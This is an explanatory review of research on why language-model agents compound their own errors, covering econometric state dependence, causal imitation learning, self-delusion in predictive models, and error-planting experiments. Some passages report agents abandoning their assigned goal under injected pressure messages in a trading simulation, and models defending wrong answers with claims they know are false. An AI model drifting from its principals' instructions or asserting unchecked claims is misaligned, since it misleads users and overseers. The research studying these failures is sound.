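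### Giving each run its own baseline

A common remedy is fixed effects, where the analyst gives each run its own baseline error rate and tests only whether errors within that run tend to follow one another. This removes the effect of anything that stays constant during a run, including the difference between the easy and hard tasks.

Using the run's own baseline also introduces a bias in the other direction. Suppose a ten-step run contains exactly two errors. If a given step is an error, one of the other nine steps is also an error, a rate of 11%. If the given step is a success, two of the other nine are errors, a rate of 22%. Errors therefore seem to make further errors less likely relative to the run's baseline, even though the steps are independent.

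Nickell (1981), in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*, derived expressions for this bias. When the lag's true weight is $\rho$ and each run has $T$ steps, it is approximately

$$-\frac{1+\rho}{T-1}$$

Adding more runs does not shrink the fixed-effects bias, which depends on the length of each run. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the true weight is 0. A regression that pools all the runs estimates it as 0.14, the gap between 31% and 17%, while fixed effects with ten-step runs give −0.11. An analyst would wrongly conclude from the first estimate that errors cause more errors, or from the second that agents learn from them. With 50-step runs, the fixed-effects bias is only −0.02.

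Beck and Katz put the bias at around 50% when there are two or three time periods and consider it small from about 20 periods. In their simulations at that length, ordinary least squares with fixed effects did about as well as one specialized correction and much better than another. For shorter series, *Estimating Dynamic Panel Models* (Hausman and Pinkovskiy, 2017) proposes an estimator that calculates the bias as a function of the lag's weight and solves for the weight that fits.

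The choice of method can also change the conclusion substantially in real data. *Don't Put Lagged Dependent Variables in Mixed Models* (Allison, 2015) analyzes the wages of 595 people over seven years. It starts with a mixed model, a popular method that gives each person a random baseline and assumes the baseline is unrelated to the predictors. That assumption must be false when last year's wage is a predictor, because the person's baseline affected that wage too. The mixed model gave last year's wage a weight of 0.87 and estimated that an extra year of education raises wages by about 1%. A method that allows the baseline to be related to last year's wage gave a weight of 0.41, less than half as large, and an education effect of about 4%.

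Some of the remaining effect may be spurious, because fixed effects and similar methods remove only the influence of factors that stay constant. Heckman illustrated this with another urn, in which someone replaces some of the balls at random after each draw, regardless of the color drawn. Past draws are then informative about the present mixture, but less so as time passes. The unmeasured factors in his employment data drifted in this way, and he showed that treating them as permanent gives the wrong answer about state dependence.

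Long agent runs probably have many such factors. For example, an agent might spend steps 20 to 35 in a badly documented part of a program and then return to familiar code. Suppose every run alternates between stretches with a 5% error rate and stretches with a 35% error rate, with a 10% chance of switching at each step. The error rate is then 29% after an error and 18% after a success, though again earlier errors have no causal effect on later ones. Fixed effects cannot remove this difference, however long the runs are, because all the runs have the same long-run error rate.

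This bias is upward and Nickell's is downward, so they may partly cancel in runs of moderate length. Even an estimate near zero is therefore hard to interpret. The same corrections and doubts apply when researchers use recorded runs to estimate how much one failed tool call raises the chance that the next will fail.

### Instruments in imitation learning

Economists have another method for cases where a hidden factor affects both a supposed cause and its outcome. They look for an instrument, a third variable that shifts the cause but is unrelated to the hidden factor. A valid instrument has to meet three conditions: it is independent of the hidden factor, it affects the outcome only through the cause, and it does affect the cause. If $Z$ is the instrument, $X$ the cause and $Y$ the outcome, all with an average of zero, then in the simplest linear case the effect is

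$$\beta = \frac{E[ZY]}{E[ZX]}$$

The numerator measures how the outcome varies with the instrument, and the denominator measures how the cause varies with it. The hidden factor drops out because it is unrelated to the instrument.

In the driving example, the previous signal, $x_{t-1}$, can serve as an instrument for the previous action. The part of $x_{t-1}$ that the current signal does not predict has a covariance of 0.19 with the previous action, because the expert was responding to $x_{t-1}$ at the time. Its covariance with the current action is 0, because the expert now responds only to the current signal. Dividing the second covariance by the first gives the last action its correct weight of 0.

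Swamy and colleagues brought this idea to imitation learning. In their main example, a pilot demonstrates how to fly a quadcopter straight on a windy day. A gust turns the craft to the left, which carries it to the left, and the same gust still affects its heading at the next step. The recording then shows the craft on the left and turning further left. A policy trained by behavioural cloning may learn to do the same, although the pilot never intended it. To prevent this, Swamy and colleagues use the craft's earlier position as the instrument, because it came before the gust and so is unrelated to it, but still helps to determine where the craft is now.

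One of their two proposed algorithms, DoubIL, needs a simulator. It first clones the expert in the ordinary way. Then it starts from each recorded position, simulates the next position using the clone's action, and trains a second policy to predict the expert's recorded action from the simulated position. The simulated position contains fresh noise instead of the original gust, so the position and the action no longer share a hidden cause.

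ResiduIL uses only the recordings and trains two networks against each other. One is the policy, and the other is trained to predict, from the earlier position, how far the policy's action will be from the expert's. The policy improves until the second network can no longer predict any difference.

In simulations of a lunar lander and two walking robots, both algorithms came closer to the expert's intended actions than behavioural cloning did. On the robots, they nearly matched the expert's performance once they had enough data. However, Swamy and colleagues added the noise themselves, and each disturbance affected only two consecutive actions, as their method assumes.

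Two papers from 2025 relax that assumption. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) shows that both algorithms got much worse when each disturbance affected three actions in a row, because the previous state was then no longer independent of the noise. The imitator has to use an older state instead, and the paper proposes a test for finding one that is old enough. The test fits a policy using a candidate state as the instrument and checks whether the leftover errors are independent of that state. In linear models, the test works only if some of the noise is not normally distributed, because with entirely normal noise, good and bad instruments both pass.

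*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes hidden factors that the expert knows from those the expert does not. For example, an airline's pricing experts know about holidays and local events that may be missing from the data, and an imitator should try to infer these from the history. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final price, but the experts do not know them when they set the profit margin, so an imitator should not copy the effect of these costs. The method uses the history up to $k$ steps ago as its instrument. It assumes that the noise from factors unknown to the expert is additive in the action and becomes independent after $k$ steps, and that the user knows $k$ or an upper limit on it.

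In a simulation of the airline problem, behavioural cloning did little better than a random policy, with or without the history, while the new method came closest to the expert. The new method's advantage over ResiduIL almost vanished as $k$ rose from 1 to 20, because a history that ended 20 steps ago contains little information about which events are affecting demand now. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers generally cannot confirm the right value of $k$ from data.

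These assumptions are hard to carry over to an agent that writes commands. Text has no obvious equivalent of additive noise. A hidden factor, such as a programmer's plan, may last for the whole task, and then no earlier step is independent of it. Programmers also act on results they saw many steps ago, so an old result can directly affect the next command, which breaks the second condition.

Researchers who can run the agent themselves can more simply create an instrument by flipping a coin. At a chosen step, they insert an error into the history if the coin lands heads and leave a correct entry if it lands tails. The coin changes what the agent reads but is independent of the task's difficulty, any plan and anything that drifts during the run. If the researchers keep the files and the length of the history the same in both cases, the coin can affect the next action only through the content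 of that entry. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent would then make an error at the next step 20% of the time whether the coin landed heads or tails, and the apparent effect of 31% against 17% would disappear.

If every inserted entry is the kind of error the researchers meant to study, they can compare the two groups directly. If some inserted entries turn out not to be errors, the formula for $\beta$ still applies, with the coin as $Z$, the presence of an error as $X$ and a later failure as $Y$. Planting errors avoids the statistical problem of the logs, but the results concern the kind of error planted, which may not resemble the errors the agent makes when left alone. An agent might notice a wrong sum that someone else inserted and still overlook its own misreading of a file.

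## Why a text predictor may read its own actions as evidence

People usually know more than they write down. A programmer may check that nothing uses a folder before deleting it, but the record of the work shows only the deletion. A reader of that record can reasonably infer that the folder was not needed. A model trained on many such records will learn the same inference, because it helps predict what comes next. Ortega and colleagues point out that the inference is not valid when the model writes the actions itself. If the model deletes a folder without checking, the deletion is no evidence that the folder was safe to delete, but the model may still treat it as evidence. The policy in the regression example made a numerical version of this mistake when it kept repeating its own deviations.

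### Conditioning and intervening

Suppose that tasks come in two equally likely types, and that an expert who knows the type picks the matching action 90% of the time. The record does not state the type. If an observer sees the expert pick action 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the task is of type 1:

$$P(\text{type 1} \mid \text{action 1}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

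The expert will then pick action 1 again with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. A model that predicts the expert well assigns the same probabilities.

Now the model acts in the expert's place. It does not know the type, so it picks each action with probability 0.5. Suppose it picks action 1. If it conditions on that action, treating it as an observation of the expert, it gives type 1 a probability of 0.9 and repeats the action with probability 0.82. But it picked at random, so the probability of type 1 is still 0.5. The model has to treat the action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which is a value set from outside that carries no information about what came before it. It then keeps the probability of type 1 at 0.5 and picks action 1 next with probability 0.5.

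Both kinds of model learn from results. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ its result, their beliefs are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The only difference is the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the chance that the expert would have taken this action if $\theta$ were true. A model that treats its action as an intervention drops this factor, so it learns about $\theta$ from the action's result but not from the action itself.

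Each time the model repeats an action, it also becomes more likely to repeat it again. If it picks action 1 a second time, its confidence in type 1 rises to 98.8%, and the chance of a third pick rises to 0.89. Over a whole run it behaves like an expert who knows the type, except that the type is a random guess. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out that an expert who already knows a fact seldom asks about it, so a model imitating the expert seldom asks either, and it acts on a guess as confidently as if it had checked. A gap in skill can have the same effect, even when the expert and the model have the same information. Someone good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a model that is worse at it will copy the habit.

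Ortega and colleagues simulated the two kinds of model playing a five-armed slot machine. Only the expert knew which arm paid best. In three runs of twenty pulls, the conditioning model settled on a wrong arm twice. In one of those runs it pulled the same wrong arm nineteen times, although that arm paid out only five times. The intervening model tried more arms at first, and by the end of each run it was pulling the best one.

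In ordinary text, the hidden fact can be anything the writer knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that cannot identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author have usually seen the name somewhere. So when the model reads its own guess at the next step, it may infer that Maxwell really is the author and write the rest of its answer accordingly.

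### When results reveal the hidden fact

Ortega and colleagues expect little harm where the observations are informative enough to reveal the hidden fact. The two-type example shows how informative they must be. Suppose each action returns a verdict, "right" or "wrong", that is accurate 80% of the time, and the model picks action 1 and reads "wrong". Conditioning multiplies the odds of type 1 by 9 because of the action and divides them by 4 because of the verdict. The model then gives type 1 a probability of 69%, while an intervening model gives it 20%. If the verdicts are 95% accurate, the probabilities are 32% and 5%.

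Over a long run, the model is sure to recover from a wrong belief only if the verdicts are more reliable than the expert, which here means accurate more than 90% of the time. Below that, once the model is confident in the wrong type, its own actions strengthen the belief faster than the verdicts weaken it, and it can stay wrong forever. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found similarly sharp boundaries in simulations with five options. Where conditioning failed, the model kept repeating its first pick and was right only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 steps. Conditioning succeeded over a wider range of verdict accuracies when the expert made more mistakes, because a less reliable expert's actions are weaker evidence.

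The results a coding agent gets from its commands are often very reliable. If it guesses a file name and gets an error because no such file exists, it should drop the guess. A wrong guess is more likely to last when no result shows that it was wrong. For example, deleting a folder usually prints nothing, even if another program needed it.

An agent is right to ignore its own actions as evidence only if the history already contains whatever those actions reflect about the hidden fact. Swamy and colleagues state this assumption formally. A harness can break it. Suppose an agent reads a settings file and chooses a database accordingly, and the harness then removes the file's contents from the history to save space. The choice is now the only trace of what the file contained, so the agent would lose information by ignoring it.

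### A guess about who is acting

Past actions are also evidence about what sort of agent took them. Douglas and colleagues show that this evidence can mislead a model even when nothing about the environment is hidden. The model chooses an action as if a less competent agent were going to choose the later ones, a problem they call predictor-policy incoherence.

Their example is a card game with three rounds. In each round, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. One player in eight plays three diamonds and wins. Half start with a heart and half of those win, which is a quarter of all players. Winners who started with a heart therefore outnumber the others two to one. If the model has to act as a winner would, it starts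 with a heart with probability 2/3 and with a diamond with probability only 1/3.

This prediction about the players is exactly right, but playing by it is a poor strategy. The model avoids a first diamond because most of the players it learned from would have wasted it, even though the model itself would always follow that diamond with two more, as every winner who started that way did.

Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on its own winning games. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's probability of action $a$ in state $s$, one round of retraining gives

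$$\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s) = P_\pi(a \mid s, \text{win})$$

They measure incoherence by how far $\mathcal{G}(\pi)$ differs from $\pi$, and they prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy. In the card game, the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. The proof assumes finitely many states, actions and steps, a win or loss that comes only at the end, and a starting policy that gives every action some chance. It also assumes that the model learns perfectly in each round.

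A model that guesses from its history what kind of writer is acting could also turn one error into several. Suppose half the writers in the training data are careful and make an error at 5% of steps, while the other half are careless and make one at 35%. These are the error rates of the easy and hard tasks in the econometric example, so the chance of an error is again 31% after an error and 17% after a success. A model that predicts these writers well will reproduce both rates when it acts. If a researcher then replaced a correct first step in its history with an error, the chance of an error at the second step would rise from 17% to 31%. The model would therefore show real state dependence, learned from a spurious correlation in the training data.

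The size of this effect depends on how sure the model already is of its own competence. If it starts 99% certain that the writer is careful, a first error raises its estimate of the chance of a second only from about 5% to 7%. Training that gives a model a firm and competent character could therefore remove most of the effect without teaching it anything about interventions.

### Models that recognize their own text

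Both arguments assume that a model reads its own words the same way it reads anyone else's. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested this with five post-trained models that had answered the same 20 prompts. They measured how uncertain each model was about the next token as it read its own answers and those of the other four. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own. Llama-3.1-70B without post-training showed no such difference. In OLMo-3, a model with published versions from each stage of training, the difference first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only for text labeled as the assistant's. Later stages extended it to text without that label.

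Post-trained models therefore process their own text differently, which they would have to do to discount their own actions. But the difference is that they are more confident about the next word, whereas discounting would make them less ready to build on their guesses. A model can be surer of the next word without being surer of a fact, so the result is compatible with models either discounting their own actions or reading them as evidence. Asvin G. and Lindsey also used simple chat prompts, and they do not know how the effect behaves in agents, whose own words alternate with large amounts of tool output.

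Some models can also tell whether they meant to write something, though Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls such abilities highly unreliable. Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into an answer by Claude Opus 4.1, and the model afterwards called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the model's internal pattern for "bread" to its activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intended. Its response must therefore have depended on some trace of its earlier state. Even a perfect memory of its intentions would not be enough to keep a model from treating its own guess as evidence. A model that guesses "Maxwell" does intend to write "Maxwell", so it would also have to remember that it had no grounds for the name.

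### Training on its own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy they call counterfactual teaching. The model acts, and at each step an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done. The model learns to predict the expert's answer, but the run continues from the model's own action. The model's past actions then carry no information about the hidden fact, so it learns not to treat them as evidence. Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert, because they don't show what would have happened after a different action. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) avoids this problem by having the imitator explore the environment. The imitator learns from that experience to infer the hidden fact, then infers it for the expert's recordings too.

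Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also lose the delusion without an expert, as long as it trains on its own actions together with their real results. In such data, the action and the hidden fact are independent, so an ordinary predictor learns the correct relation between them without any notion of an intervention. They tested this on a small model and a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings were the same in every game and five changed. The expert always knew the code, so the model learned to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches. Training on its own attempts mostly corrected this prediction, as a measure of the gap between the predicted and true odds fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model's success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

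The evidence for the second argument is more mixed. A model was trained on every possible game of tic-tac-toe and told to play as a winner. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83. But the incoherence measure did not fall steadily, and for games in which the model moved first it ended slightly higher than it began, though the proof guarantees a decline only in the limit.

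Esanu, in *Scrutinizing the foundations*, objects that training on human feedback reduces the mismatch between training text and generated text but does not explicitly address the hidden fact that causes the delusion. The padlock result suggests that training doesn't have to address the hidden fact explicitly, but the feedback must depend on it. For example, a failing test suite will penalize an agent that wrongly assumed a function existed. But a human rater who cannot check who wrote the paper may reward the confident answer "Maxwell".

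### Can a model learn about causes from text?

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, show that passive data, such as the text used in pre-training, can teach a model to act and learn from the consequences. They trained an agent only to imitate an expert who first changed each of five variables to see what it affected, and then used the findings to raise one of them. Variable D never affected variable E in training but was the main influence on it in testing, and the agent still discovered this from its own experiments and came close to the best possible reward. A language model with no training beyond next-word prediction also applied an experimental strategy to a new case after seeing four worked examples that included explanations.

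These results are compatible with the delusion argument, because the expert in these demonstrations did not know the answer at the start. The order of the experiments did not depend on the hidden structure, so $P(a \mid \theta)$ was the same for every $\theta$ and conditioning did no harm. By the time the expert's choices did depend on the structure, the results that revealed it were already in the record. Lampinen and colleagues note that much human text has this form, including descriptions of debugging, but that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners. The risk to an agent therefore depends on whether its record resembles that of a programmer who finds a bug by trial and error, leaving the evidence in the log, or that of one who has known the code for years and goes straight to the right file.

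### How the theory differs from copying

Confident false statements are not by themselves a sign of this delusion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to the statistics of pre-training and to tests that reward guessing, an explanation that doesn't involve the model's earlier words. A finding in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) is closer to evidence of it. After giving a wrong yes-or-no answer, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often defended it with false claims that they identified as false when asked separately. The earlier answer evidently affected the later claims, but the paper attributes this to a pull towards consistency, which could exist without any inference about what a writer knew.

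The theory makes predictions that plain text copying does not. If the model is only copying, an action in the history should make the same action more likely regardless of who usually takes it. Under the theory, the increase depends on how much the people who usually take that action know. In the two-type example, the chance of repeating the action is 0.82 if the expert is right 90% of the time, 0.52 if the expert is right 60% of the time, and 0.50 if the expert guesses. Stating the type in the task should also remove the effect, because the action then gives no new information about the type.

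A further test compares the model's forecast before it acts with the average of its possible forecasts afterwards. Before the model acts, its forecast for the second action is 0.50. Afterwards it is 0.82 or 0.18, depending on which action it sampled, and these average to 0.50. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) calls this equality the martingale property, and any model that conditions consistently must have it. A model that fails the test is not following the theory exactly, but passing is only weak evidence that it is, because a model that repeats its last action with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses as before would also pass.

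The theory and copying differ most clearly in what they predict about the agent's other actions. Copying makes an agent that has deleted a folder more likely to issue the same deletion again. The theory predicts that the agent will skip the search for programs that use the folder and tell the user that no programs used it, although neither the search nor the claim appears in its history.

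## Experiments that plant errors in the history

Researchers can test whether an agent's errors cause further errors by planting some in its history, since the difficulty of the task cannot have caused the planted errors. Sinha and colleagues used a task so simple that they could generate an entire false history with a program.

### A running sum

The model first receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn gives it one or more of these words, and it has to look up their numbers, add them to its running total and reply with the new total. In an example from the paper, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, so the first reply is 57. The next two words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring the total to −39.

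An agent that books a flight has to decide what to check, know how to check it, and then carry out the checks one after another. If it fails late in a long task, any of these could be the cause. Sinha and colleagues wanted to study only the last step, which they call execution, so they supplied the plan by naming the words and the knowledge by putting the dictionary in the prompt. Other researchers had argued that models that fail on long versions of simple puzzles cannot really reason. Sinha and colleagues suspected that such models know what to do but make mistakes while doing it.

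The models tested were Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma3, with 4 to 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs with one word per turn and had to answer without writing out its reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take about 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

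The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they were given each number directly and had to add it to their previous total, they did better than on the full task, but their accuracy still declined slowly. The difficulty seems to be updating a running total that exists only in the model's own earlier replies.

### Planting wrong totals

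Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of past errors from the effect of a long history. They replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If none of the replies are wrong, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from the length of the history. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong replies rises, the errors caused the further drop, because the length is the same.

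With a clean history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and it fell further as the researchers planted more errors. The task has no files or database that an error could damage, so the planted errors could affect the model only through what it read.

Larger models did better at turn 100 when the history was clean, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. Planted errors still made them worse. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. The worked examples in the prompt show the model how to answer correctly, and its own earlier replies then serve as further examples. A larger model is better at continuing patterns in its input, including mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, they described this as drift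 "toward a personality that makes errors". This resembles the earlier argument that a model may infer from an error that the writer is careless, though a model that only continued the pattern would behave the same way.

The paper says in one place that self-conditioning increases with model size, and elsewhere only that size does not reduce it. The weaker claim is safer, because a model that is nearly perfect on a clean history has more accuracy to lose. We also can't infer much from the results at high error rates about a good agent that makes occasional mistakes. A history in which most totals are wrong is close to a long list of incorrect worked examples, and a model that learns from it is doing ordinary in-context learning.

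### Which total should the model continue from?

A wrong total in the history makes it unclear what the next answer should be. Suppose a planted reply gives the first total in the example as 67 instead of 57. The model's next answer is −29 if it continues from 67, and −39 if it recomputes the sum from the dictionary. The instructions are to give the sum of all turns, which favors −39. But without written reasoning, even the large models could not reliably add more than about six values in one turn, so by turn 100 a model practically has to continue from an earlier total.

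Sinha and colleagues allow for this by defining turn accuracy so that a turn counts as correct if it changes the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. The answer −29 would therefore count as correct, and a model that repaired the total would be marked wrong. Comparing each answer with the true total would cause a worse problem. If a quarter of the planted totals were wrong, a model that always continued from the previous total without arithmetic errors would score only 75%.

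Models tend to accept a stated result, even when the correct working is in front of them. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) took 147 problems that the small model Qwen 2.5-3B had solved correctly and attached a wrong final answer to the model's own correct steps. When asked for the answer, the model gave the wrong one 69% of the time. An agent that finds a wrong total in its history may likewise accept it and build on it. That would be over-reliance if the agent could have found the right total, but it is a different fault from becoming more likely to make new mistakes.

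### Models that reason before they answer

Developers use reinforcement learning to train thinking models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off. With thinking on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same at every planted error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever text it sees. The cause may instead be that the harness removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each new turn independently. In support of the second, they observed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

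This observation seems to conflict with the definition of turn accuracy. A model that ignores its earlier totals has to add up every word since the start, which gives the true total. If the previous total was a planted error, that answer would be wrong under the definition. Since accuracy held steady, either the models did use the last total without discussing it, or the true total was scored as correct. If the true total was scored as correct, some of the errors attributed to models running without thinking would be correct additions to a wrong number. A history with errors in the early turns and a correct total at turn 99 would avoid the ambiguity, because the right answer would be the same under both ways of scoring.

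Reinforcement learning cannot be the whole explanation, at least for these models. Planted errors affected the same Qwen3 models when thinking was off, so any protection the training gave them worked only when they reasoned first.

Written reasoning did not protect every model, however. Sinha and colleagues also asked Gemma3 models to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), and the models' accuracy still fell as the error rate in the history rose. The researchers had to keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the history, because without it the models copied the format of the bare answers and stopped reasoning. They also used a program to generate flawed reasoning that matched the wrong totals, because leaving correct reasoning next to a wrong total would have tested how the models deal with contradictions.

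The Gemma3 models differed from the Qwen3 thinking models both in their training and in whether they could see their earlier reasoning, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. Leaving flawed reasoning in the history of a Qwen3 thinking model would be a more direct test. If its accuracy then fell, removing earlier reasoning would explain much of the original result.

### Checking totals and shortening the history

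Telling the model to check its work did not solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues instructed models to re-examine their previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models with chain-of-thought prompting did better at first, but the checks used so much text that the models ran out of room sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and often made mistakes in the check itself, including arithmetic errors.

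A sliding window, which showed Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns, worked better, and the model kept going for longer as the window became smaller. The window suits a running sum because the latest total contains everything required from earlier turns, but it would not suit a task that depends on older results. Because the window shortens the history as well as removing old errors, this test alone does not show how much of the gain came from removing the errors.

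Sinha and colleagues had the model answer several times and took the most common answer. This helped only slightly, and far less than chain-of-thought prompting, even though they matched the amount of text the two methods produced. Reasoning in sequence therefore seems to help in a way that extra computation alone does not.

### Similar failures in agent tasks

A running sum repeats one kind of step, whereas an agent usually chooses among many different actions. Sinha and colleagues left more varied actions to future work in the earlier version of their paper. The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds an analysis of failed runs from three agent benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (finding and buying a product), and GAIA (questions that require tools such as web search).

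Other researchers had already annotated the causes of these failures. Sinha and colleagues read the annotations and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, misjudged their progress because of their own earlier output, or planned badly because of earlier errors. They estimate that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resemble self-conditioning.

These figures are much weaker evidence than the running sum. Nobody edited a history, so a hard task or an earlier change to the environment could have caused several of the errors in a run. One of the WebShop agents, for example, looped endlessly, rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. It may have been copying itself, or it may have had no better idea. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often an agent made the same kind of mistake and recovered. Sinha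 and colleagues say they used a synthetic task partly because correctness is subjective in tasks like these.

### A counter that keeps its mistake

The running sum combines several skills in one answer. Serval (2026) scored them separately in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records one at a time. For each record, it wrote a line with a count of the records so far, the record's code in capitals, the sum of two numbers and a copied token. If the code had appeared earlier, the model had to mark the record as a duplicate instead. The model's lines stayed in its history, whether right or wrong.

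Serval tracked the hazard of each kind of error, meaning the chance that a run makes its first such error at a given step. For duplicates, the hazard rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The hazard for errors in copying the code and adding the two numbers, which Serval calls local processing, stayed roughly constant, though the data do not rule out a moderate rise.

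The rise in duplicate errors does not seem to come only from earlier mistakes. Serval repeated the analysis using only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the run, and the rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These counts are small, and Serval chose this analysis after seeing the data. A plausible alternative cause is the number of codes the model had seen by late in the run. It was no worse late in the run at spotting repeats of codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, but it missed repeats from much further back, which could only occur late. It also began to report new codes as duplicates once it had seen many codes.

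Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each new record. The block made the input only about 14% longer at step 100 and did not stay in the history. The count went wrong in all 20 runs, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result. The effect on local processing was far smaller and possibly zero. Even a list of the codes already seen made the count go wrong in every run, although it reduced duplicate errors. A harness that adds helpful reminders could therefore make an agent lose track of something else.

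The inserted text was not the model's own output, so its effect is not self-conditioning. But once the count was wrong, it rarely recovered. To test why, Serval planted an error. At the first ordinary record from step 100 on, it raised the count in the model's line by 10 before adding the line to the history. Between 16 and 20 steps later, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. When Serval placed the correct count before each later message, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

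Sinha and colleagues' definition would count the lines after the planted error as correct, because each count is one higher than the last. The error persisted without making new errors more likely. Serval points out that the model may have relied on the previous value, followed a rule of adding one, or continued a pattern, and that the task called for carrying the value forward. Still, the jump of ten was visible in the history, and the model never corrected it.

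Serval also combined the irrelevant text with different reminders in runs of 200 steps. The table shows how many of the 20 runs had at least one wrong count, and what share of all lines had a wrong count.

| Text before each message | Runs with a wrong count | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 | 37% |
| Block and the correct count | 0 | 0% |
| Block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 | 43% |
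| Block, and the correct count once after the first error | 15 | 21% |

After the single reminder, the model often still followed its own history. In five of the runs, the count never became correct again. Repeating the reminder worked, but the researchers supplied the correct count themselves, and a real harness would need a reliable source for it.

Like the results of Sinha and colleagues, these show that the content of earlier replies affects later ones. They also show that the outcome depends on what the model has to carry from step to step. Adding 1 is easier than looking up a two-digit number and adding it, which may be why the model kept the count going for 400 steps but failed early on the running sum. Most of Serval's tests used a single 8-billion-parameter model with thinking off, so they do not show whether a thinking model would have noticed the jump.

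### Taking over from an agent that has strayed

An agent can also carry out each step correctly but pursue the wrong goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a stock-trading simulation introduced by Arike and colleagues (2025). The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input, tells the agent to maximize profit and ignore carbon emissions. During the run, messages urge the agent to protect the environment, and if it starts to do so, further messages praise the change.

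They measured how far the agent's investments had moved from its assigned goal:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \left( \frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}} \right)$$

Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the opposite goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the total budget. A score of 0 means the agent is following its goal completely, and 1 means it has abandoned the goal.

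When Menon and colleagues had models run the simulation from the start, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from the goal, but the newer models stayed close to zero drift for all 30 steps. They then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had other models continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure in their own runs, generally moved further from the goal. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

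In a harder version, the agent had to reduce emissions first and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini completed the emissions phase and ten more steps before another model took over. After a 16-step emissions phase, only GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps. After a 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did.

The history may not explain all of this, because the new model also took over the old one's stocks. Suppose it inherits $30 million of low-emission stocks and receives $10 million to invest. If it puts all the new money into profitable stocks but sells nothing, its drift score is 0.75, even though every purchase served the goal. Many models in the harder version did this. Qwen3-235B wrote that it should now maximize profit but had "no explicit sell orders", and it kept the old stocks. When Menon and colleagues removed the system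 prompt's instruction to include existing investments in decisions, GPT-5-mini also had difficulty returning fully to the goal.

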